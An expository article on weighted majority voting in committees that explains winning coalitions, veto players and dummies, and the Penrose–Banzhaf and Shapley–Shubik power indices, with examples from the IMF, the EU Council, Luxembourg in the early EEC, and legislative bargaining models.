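# Weighted majority voting in committees: how unequal votes shape decisions, incentives and outside influence

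## How a weighted majority vote works

In a weighted majority vote, committee members who hold different numbers of votes decide for or against a proposal. Each member casts all of its votes on one side. The proposal passes if the votes for it reach a fixed total, called the quota; otherwise nothing changes. Theorists write such a rule as [q; w1, ..., wn], where q is the quota and wi is the weight of member i, or the number of votes it casts.

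*The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2021) gives an example in which three members hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes and a proposal needs 51% to pass. Any two members can pass it and no member can pass it alone, so the member with 25% has the same influence as the member with 40%. Much of the theory of weighted voting is about this gap between a member's share of the votes and their influence.

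### Where committees vote by weight

*Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) traces the practice back at least to the Roman Republic, where citizens voted in blocs and some had more influence than others. Today the most familiar case is the shareholder meeting. A company usually grants one vote per share, so a shareholder's weight depends on the size of their stake, though some companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, issue two classes of shares with different voting rights. Many blockchain projects similarly let holders of a digital token vote in proportion to the number of tokens they own.

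Each member of a parliament has one vote, but if party discipline is absolute, each party acts as a single voter whose weight is its number of seats. Holler and Owen argued in 2001 that most Western parliaments operate as weighted voting systems, and *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) adopts this view.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic crisis, weights the votes of its 191 member states largely by their financial contributions. The United States has 831,394 of the 5,041,052 votes, or 16.49%, according to the IMF's table. Japan comes next with 6.14%, and Tuvalu, the smallest contributor, has 1,477 votes. Most day-to-day decisions need 50% of the votes and major ones need 85%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). The United States can therefore block any major decision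 alone, because the other 190 members hold only 83.51%. No other member can do this alone, but Japan, China and Germany could do it jointly.

The United States has let its voting share fall over the years to make room for new members while protecting its veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). The smaller share has little effect on its power to block decisions that need 85% of the vote, because a member with 16% can block them just as a member with 20% can.

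The Council of the European Union, in which ministers of the 27 member states vote on laws, has a more elaborate rule. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, write it as a combination of three weighted rules. A proposal needs the support of either 15 states that together contain 65% of the Union's population, or 24 states whatever their population, because a blocking minority must include at least four. The 24-state route hardly matters, since only 19 of the 2,925 possible groups of 24 states fall short of the 65%, according to an earlier count that Kovács and colleagues cite.

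### Winning coalitions and the roles of members

In this literature, a coalition is any set of members, whether or not they have agreed to vote together. A winning coalition is one whose combined votes reach the quota. It is a minimal winning coalition if losing any one member would leave it short of the quota.

Extra support never defeats a proposal, so a list of the minimal winning coalitions determines the result of every possible vote. A proposal passes exactly when its supporters include all the members of some coalition on the list. *A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting* (2011) warns that weights can mislead, because two committees with quite different numbers of votes may have the same list.

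A member is decisive, or pivotal, when its vote changes the outcome, given how the others vote. A member may be decisive on Monday's proposal and not on Tuesday's. Other roles are lasting features of the rule:

- A veto player belongs to every winning coalition, so nothing passes without that member. To find out whether a member has a veto, add up everybody else's votes and see whether they fall short of the quota.
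- A dictator's vote alone settles the outcome either way. Every dictator has a veto, but a veto player may still need partners, as the United States does at the IMF.
- A dummy belongs to no minimal winning coalition and so is never decisive, however many votes it holds.

### Four ways to hold seven votes

Kerman and Tenev study how a chief executive might persuade shareholders to approve an acquisition. In their example, the shareholders have seven votes between them, and a proposal needs four to pass. At first, one shareholder holds three votes and four hold one each (rule A). If one of the small shareholders sells to another, the holdings become 3, 2, 1 and 1 (rule B). If the small shareholder sells to the largest one instead, they become 4, 1, 1 and 1 (rule C). If the largest shareholder under rule B sells one vote to a one-vote holder, the holdings become 2, 2, 2 and 1 (rule D).

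| Rule | Votes held (quota 4) | Minimal winning coalitions, by votes | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3+1 (four ways); 1+1+1+1 | Apex game |
| B | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3+2; 3+1 (two ways); 2+1+1 | Apex game |
| C | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4 alone | One dictator, three dummies |
| D | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2+2 (three ways) | Three equal members, one dummy |

In an apex game, one large member wins with any one small member, and the small members can win without the large one only if all of them unite. With n members, the weights [n−1; n−2, 1, ..., 1] produce an apex game, and rule A is the case of five members. The large shareholder in A is strong but has no veto, since the four others have exactly the four votes they need. If one of those four is removed, the rule becomes [4; 3, 1, 1, 1], an example from *A Toric Approach to Social Choice Theory* (Turna and Wormleighton, 2026). The large member then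 has a veto, because the small members have only three votes between them.

In rule C the largest shareholder has a majority, so the other three cannot affect the outcome. In rule D any two of the two-vote holders reach the quota without the one-vote holder, while a two-vote holder and the one-vote holder together have only three votes and lose. The one-vote holder therefore has a seventh of the votes but can never change the result. A shareholder with a single vote is sometimes decisive in A and B, but never in C or D.

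### Different numbers, the same rule

The second-largest shareholder in rule B has twice as many votes as each of the two smallest, but the extra vote gives it no advantage over them. The largest shareholder wins with any one of the other three, and those three win if they all unite. Exactly the same combinations win under [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. Kerman and Tenev, who take the pair from earlier work by Taylor and Zwicker, call such voting problems equivalent. The shareholder who bought a second vote and so moved the company from A to B did change the rule, because the others now have one fewer small member to win over, but the buyer can still do no more than a one-vote holder can.

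Multiplying every weight and the quota by the same number leaves the rule unchanged. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (Kurz 2013) gives a less obvious example of equivalent weightings: [2; 1, 1, 1] and [5; 4, 3, 2] are the same rule, because in both any two members win. Similarly, suppose four disciplined parties hold 45, 44, 8 and 3 seats in a parliament of 100, and a majority takes 51. This is rule D with different numbers. Any two of the three largest parties can govern, so the party with 8 seats has as much voting power as the party with 45, and the smallest party is a dummy.

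The same rule can be written with many different weights and quotas. A rule is called homogeneous if some choice of them makes every minimal winning coalition total exactly the quota. *Fishburn Numbers Count Homogeneous Games* (2026) studies these rules. Rule A already meets the condition. Rule B's original numbers do not, because the two largest holders together have five votes, one more than the quota, but the equivalent [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] does.

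### Luxembourg in 1958

The best-known real example of a dummy is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority took 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had no voting power even though, as *Voting in the European Union* points out, it had a quarter of Germany's votes with a population two hundred times smaller.

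Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. As *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) explains, Luxembourg's one vote could matter only if the supporters among the other members had exactly 11 votes. That was impossible because every other member had an even number of votes. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) lists four minimal winning coalitions, none of which includes Luxembourg: the three large states together, and each pair of large states with Belgium and the Netherlands. Kovács and colleagues credit Brams and Affuso, in 1976, with what was probably the first academic demonstration that Luxembourg had no voting power.

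The textbook account is too simple, though. Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, found that the treaty applied the plain 12-vote rule only where it required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. In other weighted votes, at least four of the six states also had to agree. This double requirement is equivalent to [10; 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1]. The three large states then have nine votes together and need one more supporter, so if Belgium and the Netherlands both refuse, Luxembourg's vote decides the outcome.

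Mayer also considers what would follow if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had agreed on a position among themselves and then cast their five votes together. Any two of the three would form a majority inside the bloc, so Luxembourg would have as much influence there as Belgium. This second point assumes the three governments acted this way, for which Mayer has historical arguments but no voting records. The first point relies only on the text of the treaty, and it is enough to show that Luxembourg was powerless in just one type of decision.

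### What the quota does

A rule is proper if two disjoint groups cannot both win. Otherwise, a committee could pass both a proposal and its opposite on the same division of opinion. A rule is strong if at least one side wins however the members split, so there is never a deadlock. Gvozdeva and Slinko (2009), in *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games*, call a rule with both properties constant-sum, and under such a rule exactly half of all possible coalitions win. The company's four rules are all constant-sum because, with seven votes in total, one side of any split has at least four and the other at most three. In rule A, 16 of the 32 possible coalitions win, and in each of the other rules, 8 of 16 win.

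A quota above half the votes guarantees that a rule is proper. If the company lowered its quota to three, the large shareholder in rule A could pass a proposal alone, and three small shareholders could pass the opposite one. But a rule with a low quota can still be proper. Under [4; 3, 3, 3], the quota is less than half of the nine votes, yet winning takes two of the three members, so two disjoint groups cannot both win. Kurz proves that a weighted rule is proper if and only if some equivalent weighting has a quota above half the votes. A weighted rule is strong if and only if some equivalent weighting has a quota of half the votes or less.

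Raising the quota makes proposals harder to pass. It also changes who can do what, sometimes in ways that the weights give no hint of. Suppose the company raises its quota from four to five:

- In rule A the four small shareholders no longer have enough votes, so the large shareholder gains a veto. But the large shareholder now needs two partners, where one used to be enough.
- In rule B the second vote finally counts. The largest shareholder, who also gains a veto, can win with the two-vote holder alone but would otherwise need both of the one-vote holders.
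- In rule C the dictator keeps a veto and needs one partner.
- In rule D any three of the four shareholders reach five votes and no two of them do. The former dummy is now the equal of everyone else.

If the quota in rule D rises further, to six votes, the three larger holders must all agree and don't need the one-vote holder, who is a dummy again. At seven, every shareholder has a veto, including the one-vote holder.

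A higher quota makes deadlock more likely. With a quota of five, a split of four votes against three leaves both sides short, so the status quo continues. In a large body with a demanding rule, most possible splits end this way. Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, counted the coalitions in the Council of the European Union when it had 28 members. Of 268,435,456 possible coalitions, 30,340,718 could win, or about 11%, compared with 50% under a constant-sum rule.

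### Vetoes written as weights

Some committees with no formal weights still vote by a weighted rule. The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members with one vote each. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour, and each of the five permanent members can veto it. Turna and Wormleighton write this as a quota of 39, with seven votes for each permanent member and one for each of the other ten. The permanent members together have 35 votes and need four more, which makes nine states in all. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen members have 4 × 7 + 10 = 38 votes, one short of the quota.

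Seven is the smallest whole number of votes that gives each permanent member a veto. If each permanent member has M votes and the quota is 5M + 4, the other fourteen members together have 4M + 10 votes, which is below the quota only when M is greater than 6. This translation leaves out abstention, which in practice lets a permanent member decline to support a resolution without blocking it. It also doesn't apply to procedural votes, where, as Kerman and Tenev note, no country has a veto. Any nine members are enough in those votes, so the rule is [9; 1 fifteen times].

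Weights cannot describe every voting procedure. Turna and Wormleighton mention the passage of a bill in the United States as a standard counterexample. Two groups can each pass a bill if each contains the president, a bare majority of the House of Representatives and a bare majority of the Senate. If a senator who is only in the first group trades places with a representative who is only in the second, the first group loses its Senate majority and the second loses its House majority, so neither can pass the bill. Under a weighted rule, if both groups reached the quota before the trade, at least one would still reach it afterwards, because the trade does not change their combined votes.

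### Four views of the weights

There are several views about what the weights are for. One is that a vote counts only when it is decisive. Supporters of this view compute power indices, which measure how often a member's vote is decisive under stated assumptions about how members vote. Another view treats votes as something members trade in bargaining, for a return proportional to their weight. People who design committees have argued for giving more votes to the members with the best judgment, or to those with the most at stake. On any of these views, the value of a weighting also depends on whether members inform themselves and vote as they believe, whether an outsider can steer them with information or money, and whether the committee can bind itself to its decisions and to its own rule.

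## The view that a vote counts only when it is decisive

On this view, a member's power is the chance that its vote changes the result. Much of the disagreement in this literature is over what to assume about the other members' votes when calculating that chance.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, credit the first scientific study of voting power to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist who published it in 1946. Political scientists overlooked it. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, worked out much the same measure in 1965, and the sociologist James Coleman published variants of it in 1971. Neither knew of Penrose's work. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different index in 1954, derived from bargaining theory.

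### Two ways of counting

Penrose began with how often a member ends up on the winning side. Suppose that each shareholder in rule A, where the holdings are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and the quota is four, votes by tossing a coin. There are 32 equally likely ways for the votes to fall. The large shareholder loses only when all four small ones oppose it, so it is on the winning side in 30 of the 32. Each small shareholder is on the winning side in 18. But even a dummy would be there in 16, by luck. Penrose removed the luck by doubling the probability of success, r, and subtracting one:

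ψ = 2r − 1

This gives 7/8 for the large shareholder, 1/8 for each small one and zero for a dummy. ψ is also the probability that the member is decisive. The other four shareholders can vote in 16 ways, and the large shareholder is decisive in all but the two in which they are unanimous. A small shareholder is decisive only when the others cast exactly three votes in favour. This happens in two of 16 cases, when only the large shareholder is in favour and when only the three other small ones are.

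In general, if η(i) is the number of coalitions of other members that lose without member i and win with it, and n is the number of members, then

ψ(i) = η(i) / 2^(n−1)

Banzhaf cared only about how members compare with one another, so he divided each member's count by the total for all members. The resulting shares, called the Penrose–Banzhaf index, always add up to one. In rule A, the index is 7/11 for the large shareholder and 1/11 for each small one.

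Shapley and Shubik imagined instead that members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in a random order. The member who brings the total up to the quota is pivotal, and a member's index is the fraction of all n! orders in which it is pivotal. As a formula,

φ(i) = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over the same coalitions that Penrose counted and s is the number of members in each. In rule A the large shareholder is pivotal when it comes second, third or fourth of the five, so its index is 3/5. The four small shareholders divide the remaining 2/5 equally, at 1/10 each.

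| Rule | Shareholder | Share of votes | Shapley–Shubik index | Chance of being decisive (ψ) | Penrose–Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 votes | 3/7 | 3/5 | 7/8 | 7/11 |
| A | 1 vote (each of four) | 1/7 | 1/10 | 1/8 | 1/11 |
| B | 3 votes | 3/7 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 votes | 2/7 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B | 1 vote (each of two) | 1/7 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C | 4 votes | 4/7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
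| C | 1 vote (each of three) | 1/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 votes (each of three) | 2/7 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| D | 1 vote | 1/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one small shareholder sells to another and the company moves from A to B, the largest shareholder loses power without selling any shares. Its Shapley–Shubik index falls from 3/5 to 1/2. The two remaining one-vote holders, who also took no part in the sale, gain as much power as the buyer.

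Felsenthal and Machover explain ψ with a bet. You will gain £1 million if a committee passes a proposal and lose £1 million if it doesn't. You know the voting rule but nothing about the members. If a member offers to sell you its vote on the proposal, that vote is worth at most ψ times £1 million to you. In rule A, this is £875,000 for the large shareholder's three votes and £125,000 for a small shareholder's one.

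Banzhaf himself criticized the board of supervisors of Nassau County, New York. In Banzhaf's account, the six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16. Any two of the three largest could pass it, so the other three, with a sixth of the votes, were dummies. But Banzhaf seems to have had the quota wrong, and as with Luxembourg, the charge of powerlessness depended on a detail of the rule. If the board in fact required 19 votes, the two largest members together were one vote short, and even a member with a single vote could sometimes decide the outcome.

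Coleman distinguished a member's power to prevent action from its power to initiate action. The first is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the member left, and the second is the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. The two are equal under all the company's rules, because half of the coalitions win. If the quota in rule A rises to five, only 11 of the 32 coalitions win. All 11 would lose if the large shareholder left, so its power to prevent action is 1. Only 11 of the 21 losing coalitions would win if it joined, so its power to initiate action is 0.52.

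### What each index assumes about the other voters

Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index each give the probability that a member's vote is decisive, under different assumptions. As Petróczy and Csató explain in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023), the Banzhaf measure gives this probability if members vote independently. The Shapley–Shubik index gives it if every member has the same probability p of voting yes, and p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

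The large shareholder in rule A is decisive unless the four small ones all vote the same way, so for a given p its chance of being decisive is 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. If votes are coin tosses, p is 1/2 and the chance is 7/8. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, the chance is 1 − 1/5 − 1/5, or 3/5. The average is lower because it includes very popular and very unpopular proposals, on which the small shareholders are more likely to vote the same way.

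*Power Indices and Minimal Winning Coalitions* recommends the Penrose–Banzhaf index when voters act independently and the Shapley–Shubik index when a common belief influences them all. Petróczy and Csató prefer the Shapley–Shubik index for the Council of the European Union because they think support from some states makes support from others more likely.

According to Felsenthal and Machover, the two indices measure different things. Penrose's measures a member's influence over whether a proposal passes, which they call I-power. Shapley and Shubik's measures a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, which they call P-power. If the shareholders are voting on an acquisition that will raise or lower the value of everybody's shares, there is no prize to divide, so influence is the natural thing to measure. If the winning side splits a bonus pool, a shareholder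 will care more about its likely share of the pool.

The prize reading has a weaker foundation than its precise numbers make it seem. Shapley had no theory of how more than two parties bargain. Instead, he listed conditions that any reasonable theory should meet and proved that only one set of expected payoffs meets them all. Felsenthal and Machover point out that another, equally reasonable condition might conflict with these. Experiments and data on coalitions are needed to tell whether real bargainers divide a prize this way or in proportion to their votes.

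Confusing influence with a prize also leads people to add up voters' chances of being decisive as if they were shares of the prize. The sum generally differs from the chance that the same voters would be decisive as a bloc. In the Council of 1958, France and Germany each had a 5/16 chance of being decisive (ψ) and Belgium had 3/16, which add up to 13/16. If the three had always voted as a bloc, the bloc's ψ would have been 12/16. *Voting power measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2005) traces this mistake to the muddled way in which successive authors reinvented the subject.

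### The square-root law

Penrose also asked how much power the delegates to a council should have if they represent populations of different sizes. According to *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007), he had the United Nations General Assembly in mind. A citizen affects the council's decision only if their vote decides how their country's delegate votes and the delegate's vote then decides the outcome.

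Suppose a country has N citizens, N is odd, and they vote by simple majority. One citizen is decisive only if the others, 2j of them, split evenly. If they all toss coins, the probability of this is

(2j)! / (j! j! 2^(2j)) ≈ 1/√(πj) ≈ √(2/(πN))

In a country of a million voters, each citizen's chance of casting the decisive vote is about 1 in 1,250, and in a country of four million it is about 1 in 2,500. Quadrupling the number of voters only halves this chance because the typical gap between the two sides grows more slowly than the electorate.

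A citizen's overall influence is this probability multiplied by the delegate's chance of being decisive in the council. For all citizens to have equal influence, a delegate's power must be proportional to √N, so the country with four million voters should have twice the power of the country with one million. If it had four times the power, each of its citizens would have twice the influence of a citizen in the smaller country.

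The square root law concerns voting power, which need not rise in proportion to votes. *Voting in the European Union* proposed giving each state in the Council votes in proportion to the square root of its population and setting the quota at 62%, the level at which each state's power came closest to its share of the votes. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) also derives square-root weights, but does so by minimising the expected gap between the council's decision and the balance of opinion among all citizens. This derivation again assumes that citizens vote independently.

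Among the models considered in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018), a citizen in a country of N people has an influence of order 1/√N only if citizens vote independently. If they share an unknown leaning, as in one of Straffin's models, each is decisive with probability exactly 1/N. A country with four times the population should then have four times the power, and weights proportional to population are fair.

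*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-tossing assumption on elections in the United States and Europe, and found that the probability of a decisive vote falls roughly as 1/N, not as 1/√N. Coin tossing predicts far too many close results in large electorates. If a million voters tossed coins, a party's share of the vote would have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, so about 19 elections in 20 would finish between 49.9% and 50.1%. Real elections of that size are often won by several points, because events and campaigns move many voters in the same direction.

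Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair, and that square-root weights underrepresent people in large countries. Their evidence about citizens is hard to dismiss. It is a weaker objection to using Penrose's measure inside a small committee, where members' votes may be close enough to independent and no one is extending a coin-toss model to a million people.

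### Computing the indices

One can work out the indices for five shareholders by hand, but the IMF's 191 members can form about 3 × 10⁵⁷ coalitions, too many for any computer to go through one by one. Even checking whether a member with one vote is a dummy means finding out whether any group of the others falls exactly one vote short of the quota, which is a version of a well-known hard problem, finding a set of numbers with a given sum. Kakimura and Terai (2025) note in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* that computing either index exactly is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximation to the Shapley–Shubik index within a constant factor.

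This is the worst case, in which the weights are enormous numbers. When they are moderate, it is enough to count coalitions by their total votes. The usual device is a polynomial with a factor (1 + x^w) for each other member, where w is that member's weight. For the large shareholder in rule A it is

(1 + x)⁴ = 1 + 4x + 6x² + 4x³ + x⁴

The coefficient of x² is six because six groups of small shareholders have two votes between them. The large shareholder is decisive when the others have one, two or three votes, so the count is 4 + 6 + 4 = 14, as before. The Shapley–Shubik index needs a second variable to track the number of members in each coalition.

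The best earlier methods needed on the order of nq steps to find the Banzhaf index of all n members with a quota of q, and n²q steps for the Shapley–Shubik index. Kakimura and Terai reduce these to n + q log q and nq log q by multiplying the polynomials with the fast Fourier transform. For the IMF at an 85% quota, q is about 4.3 million, so an ordinary computer can manage even the earlier method for the Banzhaf index, which takes fewer than a billion steps. When an exact calculation would take too many steps, analysts draw random coalitions or orderings of the members and count how often each member is decisive. This works well for members who are often decisive but badly for those who rarely are, since a sample may include none of the cases in which they are decisive.

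### Power in the Council of the European Union

Kovács and colleagues computed both indices for the Council's current rule, which normally requires the support of 15 of the 27 states, together representing 65% of the population. The table compares some of their results with the share each state would have if power were proportional to the square root of population. Those shares were calculated here from the same population figures.

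| State | Population (%) | Square-root share (%) | Penrose–Banzhaf index (%) | Shapley–Shubik index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.81 | 10.1 | 12.21 | 18.14 |
| France | 15.18 | 9.0 | 10.08 | 13.60 |
| Poland | 8.20 | 6.6 | 6.21 | 6.64 |
| Sweden | 2.35 | 3.6 | 2.93 | 2.43 |
| Malta | 0.12 | 0.8 | 1.74 | 0.83 |

By Penrose's standard, the largest and smallest states have too much power and those in between too little. The population requirement favours Germany, and the requirement for 15 states favours Malta. If power should instead be proportional to population and is measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, Germany and Sweden have about as much as their populations warrant, Poland has somewhat less and Malta has seven times as much. Whether Germany has too much power therefore depends on which model of voters one accepts.

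Kovács and colleagues then added six Western Balkan countries: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. The Union's population would grow by only 3.9%, but the number of states needed to pass a proposal would rise from 15 to 19. Every state counts equally towards that number, so the smallest current members would gain on both indices and the largest would lose. Brams and Affuso described this kind of gain in 1976 as the paradox of new members. Montenegro, with 0.13% of the enlarged Union's population, would have a Penrose–Banzhaf index of 1.80%, more than Malta's 1.74% today.

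If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, the population would be 14.5% above today's, while the required number of states would rise by just one more, to 20. Every current member would then have a smaller index than it has now:

- Germany would fall from 12.21% to 10.08% on the Penrose–Banzhaf index and from 18.14% to 15.62% on the Shapley–Shubik index.
- France would fall from 10.08% to 8.29% and from 13.60% to 11.82%.
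- Poland would fall from 6.21% to 4.91% and from 6.64% to 6.10%.
- Ukraine would enter in fifth place, ahead of Poland, with 5.40% and 6.78%.

The Penrose–Banzhaf figures are an unreliable measure of gains and losses of influence when the voting rule changes. The index always adds up to 100%, so it only compares members under one rule. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of Ireland. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Ireland's chance of being decisive fell, but its index rose because most other members' chances fell by more. The small states' gain from a Western Balkan enlargement may also be a rise in the index while their chance of being decisive falls, particularly as a proposal would then need 58% of the states instead of 56%.

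The same caution applies to alliances. France and Germany have a combined Penrose–Banzhaf index of 22.3% when they vote separately, and Kovács and colleagues report 18.35% if they always vote together. Their combined chance of being decisive does not change, because a two-member bloc's chance always equals the sum of its members' separate chances. The percentage falls because the other states become decisive more often. On the Shapley–Shubik index, the pair's share rises from 31.7% to 41.1%, so the alliance benefits them on the prize reading.

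The two indices can even rank different members first. If the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia voted as one member in the Council, they would be the most powerful on the Penrose–Banzhaf index but second to Germany on the Shapley–Shubik index. This is possible because the Council's rule combines several weighted rules. Under a single weighted rule, the two indices always rank members in the same order.

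### Power in the IMF

Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, examined the IMF's votes as of March 2025. They used the Felsenthal index, which is closer to the idea of a prize. It assumes that only winning coalitions with the fewest possible members will form, that each of these is equally likely, and that the members of the one that forms share power equally. They included 188 countries and left out three whose dealings with the IMF were on hold.

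With a quota of 50%, nine countries are enough to win. The United States, Japan, China and Germany belong to every winning group of nine, so each has an index of 1/9, or 11.1%, although the United States has 16.5% of the votes and Japan 6.1%. France and the United Kingdom have 10.8% each. These six countries together hold 66% of the power, and 111 countries have an index of zero. Those 111 can still be decisive in larger coalitions, so they are not dummies.

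At the 85% quota for major decisions, the assumption about small coalitions gives the United States and Denmark the same index, which is odd because Denmark has 0.7% of the votes and, unlike the United States, no veto. The smallest winning groups have 44 countries, and the United States and Denmark belong to all of them, so each has an index of 1/44, or 2.3%. Coleman's power to prevent action distinguishes the two, because it is 1 for the United States and less than 1 for every other country.

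The IMF's Executive Board handles most of the Fund's daily business. It has 25 directors, many of whom cast the votes of a whole group of countries. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues extend the index to cover bargaining between the groups and then within them. At a 50% quota, seven directors are enough to pass a decision, and the index rises to 14.3% for each of the four largest countries but drops to 3.6% for France and the United Kingdom. Colombia, which has 0.4% of the votes but belongs to a well-placed group with Spain and Mexico, reaches 3.2%. At a 70% quota, France and the United Kingdom equal the United States at 8.3%.

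### Can one judge power without knowing preferences?

The most common complaint about power indices is that they leave out what members want, who tends to side with whom, and who decides which proposals come to a vote. Suppose the shareholders in rule A differ only over how much the company should borrow. The large shareholder wants the least, and the four small ones want different, larger amounts. If the seven votes are ordered from least borrowing to most, the middle one belongs to the most cautious small shareholder. No other level of borrowing can beat that shareholder's preferred level in a straight vote, so that shareholder effectively decides, although its ψ is only 1/8 and the large shareholder's is 7/8.

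Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices measure the power a member has from the voting rule alone, and were never meant to describe who gets their way on a particular question. A treaty on voting may be in force for decades, and its drafters cannot know which issues will come up or which governments will be allies. It would be strange to give a country fewer votes because its current government takes a middle position in every dispute.

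In *Myths and meanings of voting power* (2001), Felsenthal and Machover also argue that the study of actual power should build on the same foundations, and that the "strategic" measures their critics proposed are generalisations of Banzhaf's. Some evidence suggests that the simpler measures give similar results. Kovács and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Napel and Widgrén modelled the European Commission as a strategic proposer of laws. The relative power of states in that model was close to that given by the standard indices, provided that the Commission's aims were drawn from the same distribution as the states' own.

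The indices also assume that every decision is a choice between yes and no. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, describe a hiring committee in which three groups with six, five and three votes choose among five candidates. Any of the five can win, depending on the voting method. They extend Penrose's measure to such cases by changing one member's ranking at random and checking whether the winner changes. They still treat all rankings as equally likely, an assumption they admit has limited empirical support.

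*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which people with different blocks of votes could trade support in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices matched the power that the blocks turned out to have, while other indices and simple proportionality to votes did not. This supports using those two indices to predict how much power votes give members who bargain over them. It doesn't answer Gelman and colleagues, who object to the assumption that people in mass elections vote as if by coin toss.

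The defence from ignorance is a convincing reason to ignore today's alliances, but a much less convincing reason to assume that votes are independent coin tosses. A drafter who knows nothing about future voters could equally suppose that they share some unknown leaning, and would then allocate votes in proportion to population rather than its square root. Gelman and colleagues similarly observe that random voting is not the only general model available. Ignorance alone cannot settle the choice between these assumptions, and for large electorates the data fit a common leaning better.

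## The view that votes have a price in proportion to their weight

Shapley and Shubik forecast how winners divide a prize without describing how members bargain. Theorists who specified a bargaining procedure often reached a simpler forecast, that a member's expected share is proportional to its weight. *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2005) makes the best-known case for this.

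The argument for this view is that votes are substitutes. A buyer who needs three more votes can get them from one member with three votes or from three members with one vote each. If the member with three votes charges more than the other three combined, no buyer will approach it. If it charges less, every buyer will approach it, and it can raise its price. Competition should therefore make every vote cost the same, so that a member with k votes expects k times as much as a member with one.

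Theorists measure votes in this argument by minimum integer weights, the smallest whole numbers that produce the same winning coalitions. These can differ from the votes members formally hold. In rule B, the holdings are 3, 2, 1 and 1, but the minimum integer weights are 2, 1, 1 and 1. The second-largest shareholder's extra vote is useless, so no coalition builder has a reason to pay for it. The argument also assumes that the members have something to divide, such as a budget, a bonus pool or the posts in a government. The price is what one member pays another out of that sum, not what an outsider might pay.

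### The Baron–Ferejohn game

Snyder and colleagues work out the argument in a model of legislative bargaining that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. It goes as follows:

1. A random draw picks one member, who proposes how to divide a fixed sum among all the members.
2. The members vote on the proposal as it stands, with no amendments.
3. If the votes in favour reach the quota, everyone receives the proposed share and the game ends.
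4. If they don't, a new draw picks a proposer and the members start again.

In some versions the sum shrinks after each failed round, to represent impatience. Theorists call this discounting.

A member accepts any offer at least as good as what it can expect if the proposal fails, which is called its continuation value. This value therefore acts as the price of its vote. The proposer chooses the cheapest set of partners whose votes bring the total up to the quota, pays each of them exactly its price, gives the other members nothing and keeps the rest.

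Theorists solve the game by looking for a set of prices such that, if everyone acts on them, each member receives its price on average. They also assume that members respond only to the current proposal and ignore earlier rounds. Baron and Ferejohn found that the game has a great many equilibria without this assumption.

### The game under rule A

Suppose the shareholders in rule A, who hold 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes and need four to pass a proposal, are dividing a bonus pool that stays at $700,000. Each draw picks one of the seven votes at random and its holder proposes, so the large shareholder proposes with probability 3/7 and each small one with probability 1/7. If every vote costs the same, the large shareholder's price is $300,000 and each small shareholder's is $100,000.

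When the large shareholder proposes, it needs one more vote, so it pays a small shareholder $100,000 and keeps $600,000, or 6/7 of the pool. A small shareholder who proposes needs three more votes, and can either pay the large shareholder $300,000 or pay the three other small ones $100,000 each. It keeps $400,000, or 4/7, either way, so it has no reason to prefer either coalition.

These prices sustain themselves if small proposers invite the large shareholder one time in four. The large shareholder's expected share is then

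3/7 × 6/7 + 4/7 × 1/4 × 3/7 = 18/49 + 3/49 = 3/7

The first term covers the draws in which it proposes, and the second covers invitations from small shareholders. A small shareholder can gain from its own proposal, from an offer by the large shareholder, or from an offer by another small one:

1/7 × 4/7 + 3/7 × 1/4 × 1/7 + 3/7 × 3/4 × 1/7 = 1/7

If small proposers invited the large shareholder more often than this, its price would rise above $300,000 and they would do better to stop inviting it. If they invited it less often, its price would fall and they would all want it as a partner.

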